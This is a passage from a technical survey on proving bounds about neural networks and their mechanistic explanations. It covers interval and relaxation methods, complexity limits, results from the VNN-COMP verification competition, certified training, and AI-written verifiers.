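For a single layer, the calculation can be exact. If z has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of ReLU(z) is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Suppose the two inputs of the three-neuron network from earlier are independent standard normal variables. Then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each have standard deviation √2, and the network's average output is 0.564 + 0.564 + 0.040 = 1.168. The average residual of the two-neuron circuit is the last term, 0.040.

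In deeper networks, the inputs to later layers are no longer normally distributed. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) handles this with an algorithm that carries estimates of all cumulants up to a chosen order from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order cumulants are the covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a normal distribution.

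The study covers untrained networks with random weights. The researchers proved that, for a fixed depth and a small enough target error, their best algorithm needs fewer operations than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The theorem assumes polynomial activation functions and bounds the error averaged over random weights, so it does not guarantee the error for any individual network.

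In experiments on ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants, the highest order tested. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

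The advantage is greatest for rare events. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's input exceeds a high threshold in four-layer networks, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. That many samples would usually include no case of an event with a probability of two in a million, and finding none would show only that the probability is below about 0.0005. The estimator's typical error at such probabilities was under 30% of the true value, but its estimates come without a confidence level.

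The same approach can estimate the average difference between two networks' outputs. The researchers trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16 by reducing this estimate. It worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training on samples.

None of this yet extends to trained networks, which are the ones people want to explain. Training can make particular higher-order departures from a normal distribution important, and the algorithm would need a way to identify which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center suggests giving it "advice" that identifies them and changes with each training step. This advice would serve much the same purpose as the explanation in a compact proof, which identifies the parts of the model that the verifier can't treat as noise.

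## Cost and tightness compared: where the bounds become vacuous

Statistical guarantees work for models of any size because they allow for rare failures. So far, proofs that cover every input in a domain exist only for small models, small domains or narrow claims.

| Case | Model | Domain | Quantity bounded | Tightness | Time | Model altered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-finding, cubic proof | 8,320 parameters | All 16.8 million inputs | Accuracy | 95.3% proved, 99.9% true | 2²⁵ operations | No |
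| Modular addition | 512 ReLU neurons | All 3,481 inputs | Relative error of part of an MLP | 0.48–0.70 proved, 0.03–0.05 true | Not reported | Idealised |
| Group multiplication | 128 ReLU neurons | All 14,400 inputs | Accuracy | 50.4% proved, 100% true | 0.75 s | No |
| Image circuits | 34 neurons to 72 filters | Balls around three images | One logit | Within a preset tolerance | 3–50 min per circuit | No |
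| Sparse autoencoder | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | Box at one layer | Largest reconstruction error | 11 at radius 0.01, 51,200 at 0.5 | 1.4 min per sentence | No |
| Attention patterns | GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Box of radius 0.0005 | Most-attended token in the second layer | 41% certified, 91% survive attack | 45 min per sentence | No |
| Head outputs | GPT-2 small | Balls of 0.1–1% at one head's input | Output in one direction | Excess of 0.9–9.8% of the output's range | 22 s per head | No |
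| Quote circuit | Size of GPT-2 small | 1,280 prompts | Choice between two quotation marks | Exact | 67 s | Heavily |

The attention-pattern row is weaker than it looks, because those certificates depend on a sampled estimate of the linearisation error.

### What the tight bounds have in common

No row combines a large unaltered model, a wide domain and a tight bound on the model's output. The exact result for the quote circuit comes from a rebuilt model and a fixed list of prompts. The tight bounds on head outputs take each head's input as given, so they leave out what the earlier layers do. The proofs that cover all inputs are for one-layer models with at most 120 possible input symbols.

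Proofs with similar running times can give very different bounds. Among Gross and colleagues' max-finding proofs, those that take 2²¹ or 2²² operations give accuracy bounds from 0.0000034 to 0.702. The bounds differ because some proofs use more structure than others when adding up errors. When Gross and colleagues approximated the attention scores with a low-rank table and bounded the remainder using singular values alone, they obtained an accuracy bound of 0.284. Bounding the same remainder more carefully gave 0.675 with about the same number of operations.

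These proofs would also remain computationally feasible with a larger vocabulary. The cubic proof takes on the order of v³k² operations for a vocabulary of v tokens and inputs of k tokens. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and k = 4, that is about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations, or perhaps a minute on a modern GPU. But the theorem behind the proof applies only to a model with one attention head and no MLP, and nobody has a comparable theorem for a twelve-layer model.

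Narrow claims are easier to certify. Zhang and colleagues certified that GPT-2's predicted next token stays ahead of the 19 next most likely tokens on 45 of 50 prompts. They certified that it stays ahead of every other token in the vocabulary on only 20, mainly because their bound on the remaining 50,237 tokens is crude.

Claims about several components at once are harder to certify. At a radius of 0.002, the most-attended tokens in two particular heads were certified together on 54 of 60 prompts, and adding a third head reduced this to 45. The published circuit for indirect object identification has 26 heads. If a method could certify each of them on 95% of prompts, independently of the others, it would certify all 26 together on about 26% of prompts.

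### How fast intervals grow

The simplest bound-propagation method, IBP, becomes vacuous with depth even in a network that has no nonlinearities. Suppose every input to a linear layer ranges over an interval of half-width r. An output with weights w₁, …, wₙ then has half-width

r(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

If the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, each |wᵢ| averages √(2/(πn)), and their sum is about √(2n/π). For n = 768, the width of GPT-2 small, this is 22.1. Each layer therefore widens the intervals by a factor of about 22, and twelve layers widen them by a factor of 22.1¹², or about 10¹⁶.

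A typical perturbation doesn't grow. If we change each input by +r or −r at random, the change in an output has variance n × (1/n) × r² = r², so its typical size is still r. The same is true after each later layer.

The true worst case, like the typical case, is far below 10¹⁶. To find it, we can multiply the twelve matrices together before computing any intervals. The product again has entries with a variance of about 1/n, so any single output of the entire network can move by at most about 22r. The first layer's factor of 22 is real, but the other eleven factors come from the dependency problem. Each output of a layer reaches its extreme for a different combination of input signs, but interval arithmetic computes its bounds as if all 768 could do so at once. Zonotopes and backward substitution give the exact answer here because they preserve linear relationships.

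Real networks differ from this calculation in several ways:

- **ReLU** halves an interval centred on zero. Networks with ReLU usually start training with a variance of 2/n to compensate, which raises the factor from 22 to 31. After halving, each layer widens the intervals about 16 times, and twelve layers still give about 10¹⁴.
- **Residual connections** add a block's output to its input. If each block is a linear layer with weights a tenth as large as before, IBP widens the intervals by 1 + 2.2 = 3.2 times per block, or about a million times over twelve.
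- **Training** gives the weights structure, which can make both the true sensitivity and the interval bound larger or smaller.

LayerNorm has a larger effect, because it caps every normalised entry at about 27.7 in GPT-2 small. Zhang and colleagues use this cap to prove that, in a model whose blocks end with a LayerNorm, the width of the enclosure after each block stays below a limit that doesn't depend on depth.

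This cap is nearly uninformative, however. A typical normalised entry is about 1 in size, and an entry can reach 27.7 only if it holds almost all of the vector's length. The cap also holds for every possible input, so an enclosure that reaches it contains no information about the domain.

The next attention layer widens the intervals further. With random weights of variance 1/768, input intervals of ±27.7 produce queries and keys with intervals of about ±612 per entry. Each attention score is a sum of 64 products divided by 8, so it could be anywhere within about ±3 million. The normalised vector's length is at most 27.7, and using this limit narrows the range to about ±160. But softmax exponentiates the scores, so even ±160 allows any attention weight from almost exactly zero to almost exactly one.

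Linear relaxations avoid the growth in the linear layers, but they add enough slack elsewhere that CROWN's bounds were looser than IBP's on parts of GPT-2.

### What the theorems rule out

Several theorems limit how much a better algorithm could help. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input in a box that violates a given linear property. The proof turns logical formulas into networks. A benchmark in the field's annual competition uses the same idea (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

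Each variable in a 3-SAT formula becomes a network input between 0 and 1. The clause "a or b or not c" can become the neuron ReLU(c − a − b), which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. Two more neurons per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms zero. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether such an input exists would also solve 3-SAT quickly, and 3-SAT is NP-complete.

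The theorem is about how the worst case grows, so individual instances can still be easy. Four of the competition's verifiers solved all 100 of this benchmark's instances, which had up to 100 logical variables.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved a sharper result for interval arithmetic in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021). For any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. However, *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2020) had shown that every continuous function has a ReLU approximation whose interval bounds are nearly tight. So interval analysis cannot prove every valid robustness claim, but how loose its bounds are depends on which network computes the function.

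The convex relaxation barrier applies to methods that enclose each neuron separately, including CROWN. Salman, Yang and colleagues named it in 2019, and used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds any such method could give for a range of image classifiers. These bounds closed little of the gap between the faster methods' bounds and the results of the strongest attacks.

Relaxing several neurons jointly can give tighter bounds. In the three-neuron example, a joint relaxation of a neuron and its copy would capture that their outputs are equal, while relaxing them separately loses that equality. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved in 2024 that multi-neuron relaxations are also incomplete for ReLU networks in general, however tightly they relax any fixed number of neurons and layers. Splitting the domain into convex pieces restores completeness, as does rewriting the network with carefully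 chosen extra neurons.

Finding an explanation is hard too. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies many versions of circuit search in multilayer perceptrons. Many are intractable, some even when an approximate answer is acceptable. Some modest goals are feasible, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit by binary search, but in the version that Hadad and colleagues use, every step is itself a verification problem.

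These results rule out methods that are fast or tight on every network, but they leave open the possibility of a short proof about a particular trained network. A proof about a large model will therefore probably have to use facts about that model, and a good explanation is one source of them.

### What verifiers can handle now

VNN-COMP 2026 gives the best picture of the general-purpose tools. Its main track had 24 benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 16 for the previous year. α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances. It proved the property in 1,982 of the solved instances and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. A minimal entry that used α-CROWN without any splitting proved the property in 544 instances, so branch and bound and the other refinements account for most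 of the winner's proofs.

The overall rate of 94% says little about language models, because the benchmarks vary so much. These are the winner's results on six of them:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear approximations of an aircraft controller | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
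| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 1 to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The first row is a set of residual bounds on explanations, though its creators don't call them that. They used a separate linear formula in each of many small regions to approximate a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. The verifier had to prove that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula throughout the region. Several verifiers settled all 60 cases. The entry without splitting settled only 15, but splitting takes little computation with four inputs. Such bounds are therefore routine for a mid-sized network, provided few inputs vary.

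Parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet the winner proved all 18 VGG16 instances, some of which change only one pixel. The transformers have two or three layers and three attention heads, and they use batch normalisation, which is linear after training, instead of LayerNorm. The winner still left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved, at a perturbation of 1/255 per pixel. The benchmark excludes cases that a CROWN-like method could easily prove, so the success rate on random images would be higher. Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but a false proof would probably go unnoticed because the benchmark's creators also removed nearly all the instances with counterexamples.

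A 2026 change to the competition's file format should directly help work on explanations. The old format could not express a property involving two networks, so anyone who wanted a residual bound had to join the model and the explanation by hand. The new format, VNN-LIB 2.0, allows several networks in one specification. One benchmark has 50 such problems. Judging by its name, they involve pairs of equivalent collision-avoidance networks, which are probably tiny, with five inputs each. α,β-CROWN solved all 50, and PyRAT, which uses zonotopes that track relations between networks, solved 40.

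None of the benchmarks described in the competition report is a language model. Among the studies of explanations, the largest certified language model is GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters. Open-weight models now reach a trillion, about 2,800 times as many. This ratio understates the gap, because the GPT-2 medium certificates concern only attention in the second of 24 layers, for single short sentences, and depend on sampling. The largest unaltered model with completely proved certificates is GPT-2 small, at 124 million parameters, and those certificates cover one component at a time.

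Longer prompts add to the problem. For eight-token inputs to GPT-2 medium, Zhang and colleagues kept only 128 of 8,192 directions of change, and they attribute much of the gap between the certified rate and the rate measured under attack to this reduction. A 1,000-token prompt in a model with 7,000-dimensional vectors has 7 million directions.

### Smaller and simpler domains

Shrinking the domain always tightens the bound, but the claim may then cover almost nothing. In one competition benchmark, a classifier has to recognise an object in a room when the camera moves by as little as 0.01 millimetres. The winner proved 93 of the 100 cases, but a proof for such a small movement guarantees little. The boxes around BERT-tiny's embeddings have the same weakness.

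Reducing the number of directions is more promising than reducing the radius. Another benchmark feeds five numbers into an image generator, one for the distance to a car and four for the surroundings, and a second network estimates the distance from the generated image. The winner solved 20 of 21 cases, on networks with up to 68 million parameters. A proof covers only images that the generator can produce, but those images vary in meaningful ways. A similar domain for a language model would be a family of prompts controlled by a few variables, such as which name appears where. But these variables are discrete, and interpolating between two names again includes points that correspond to no text.

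A wider domain can also make the claim false. In the sentence-classifier benchmark, each domain is a box around the embeddings of a sentence and its paraphrases, and the classifier should give the same answer everywhere in the box. The verifiers solved every case, and in 61% of them they showed that the classifier fails somewhere in the box, so tighter bounds could not prove the claim. The proofs also cover only the classifier, which has 128 hidden neurons, and not the language model that computes the embeddings.

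### Training models that are easier to verify

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss, so that the network learns weights for which those bounds stay narrow. The competition's benchmarks include image classifiers trained this way. Ladner and colleagues report how many test images α,β-CROWN could certify within 1,000 seconds each:

| Classifier and perturbation | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
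|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

These networks are far less accurate than ordinary classifiers, which exceed 95% on CIFAR-10. The first two rows also show a new bottleneck, verification timeouts. The wider network is more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy, partly because more of its cases time out. If every image that timed out were robust, the wider network's certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the narrower one.

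A language model trained under such a penalty would presumably lose capability as well, and developers have little reason to accept that loss for the sake of an explanation. Training the explanation instead, as Ladner and Althoff did with their autoencoder, leaves the model unchanged. This seems the better use of certified training here, although changing the explanation cannot remove instability in the model.

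Changing the architecture targets the operations that make the bounds loose. In Somani's small models, encoding a quote circuit for a solver took about 113,000 logical assertions per edge with a piecewise-linear substitute for LayerNorm, 66,000 without normalisation, and 31,000 with programs in place of attention heads.

Removing an awkward part after training raised the loss less than training with a substitute from the start. At GPT-2 scale, the models trained with Somani's substitute had a loss 0.18 to 0.20 above the ordinary model's, while the model whose LayerNorms were removed after training was only 0.07 above. Even that increase is equivalent to giving up about a third of the training compute under the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, in which loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of compute.

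An architecture that looks simpler isn't always easier to verify. The traffic-sign networks restrict nearly all their weights to +1 and −1, yet no verifier in the competition proved any property of them. Most of those properties were false, but nine were still neither proved nor disproved after eight minutes each.

### Better explanations and AI-written proofs

Of these remedies, only a better explanation neither changes the model nor narrows the claim. The cubic proof for the max-finding model is the clearest success, but nobody has done the same for a model with several layers of attention and MLPs, partly because someone has to write a new theorem by hand for each architecture and task.

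AI systems could supply much of that labour. They can already write research-level mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and they can write verifiers too. Two researchers had Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months, and it came second in the 2026 competition with 3,108 instances solved. Unlike several established tools, it received no penalties for wrong answers.

However, a verifier with a good competition record can still be unsound. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a property is reported as proved, the verifier outputs only its verdict. They can catch a false verdict only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark's creators already know the answer. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs from every verifier as a longer-term goal. With such proofs, it would matter much less whether a person or an AI system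 wrote the verifier.

More labour won't help where there is no structure to find, as with most of the noise left over in the max-finding model's attention matrices. Someone who wants a tight bound more than a short proof can multiply the matrices instead. For one GPT-2 head, computing the full table of attention scores between tokens would take about v²d, or 2 × 10¹² operations, which is trivial for a GPU. This works because the path is linear, apart from LayerNorm. Once the noise passes through an MLP or a softmax, there is no single table to compute, and the proof must use worst-case enclosures.
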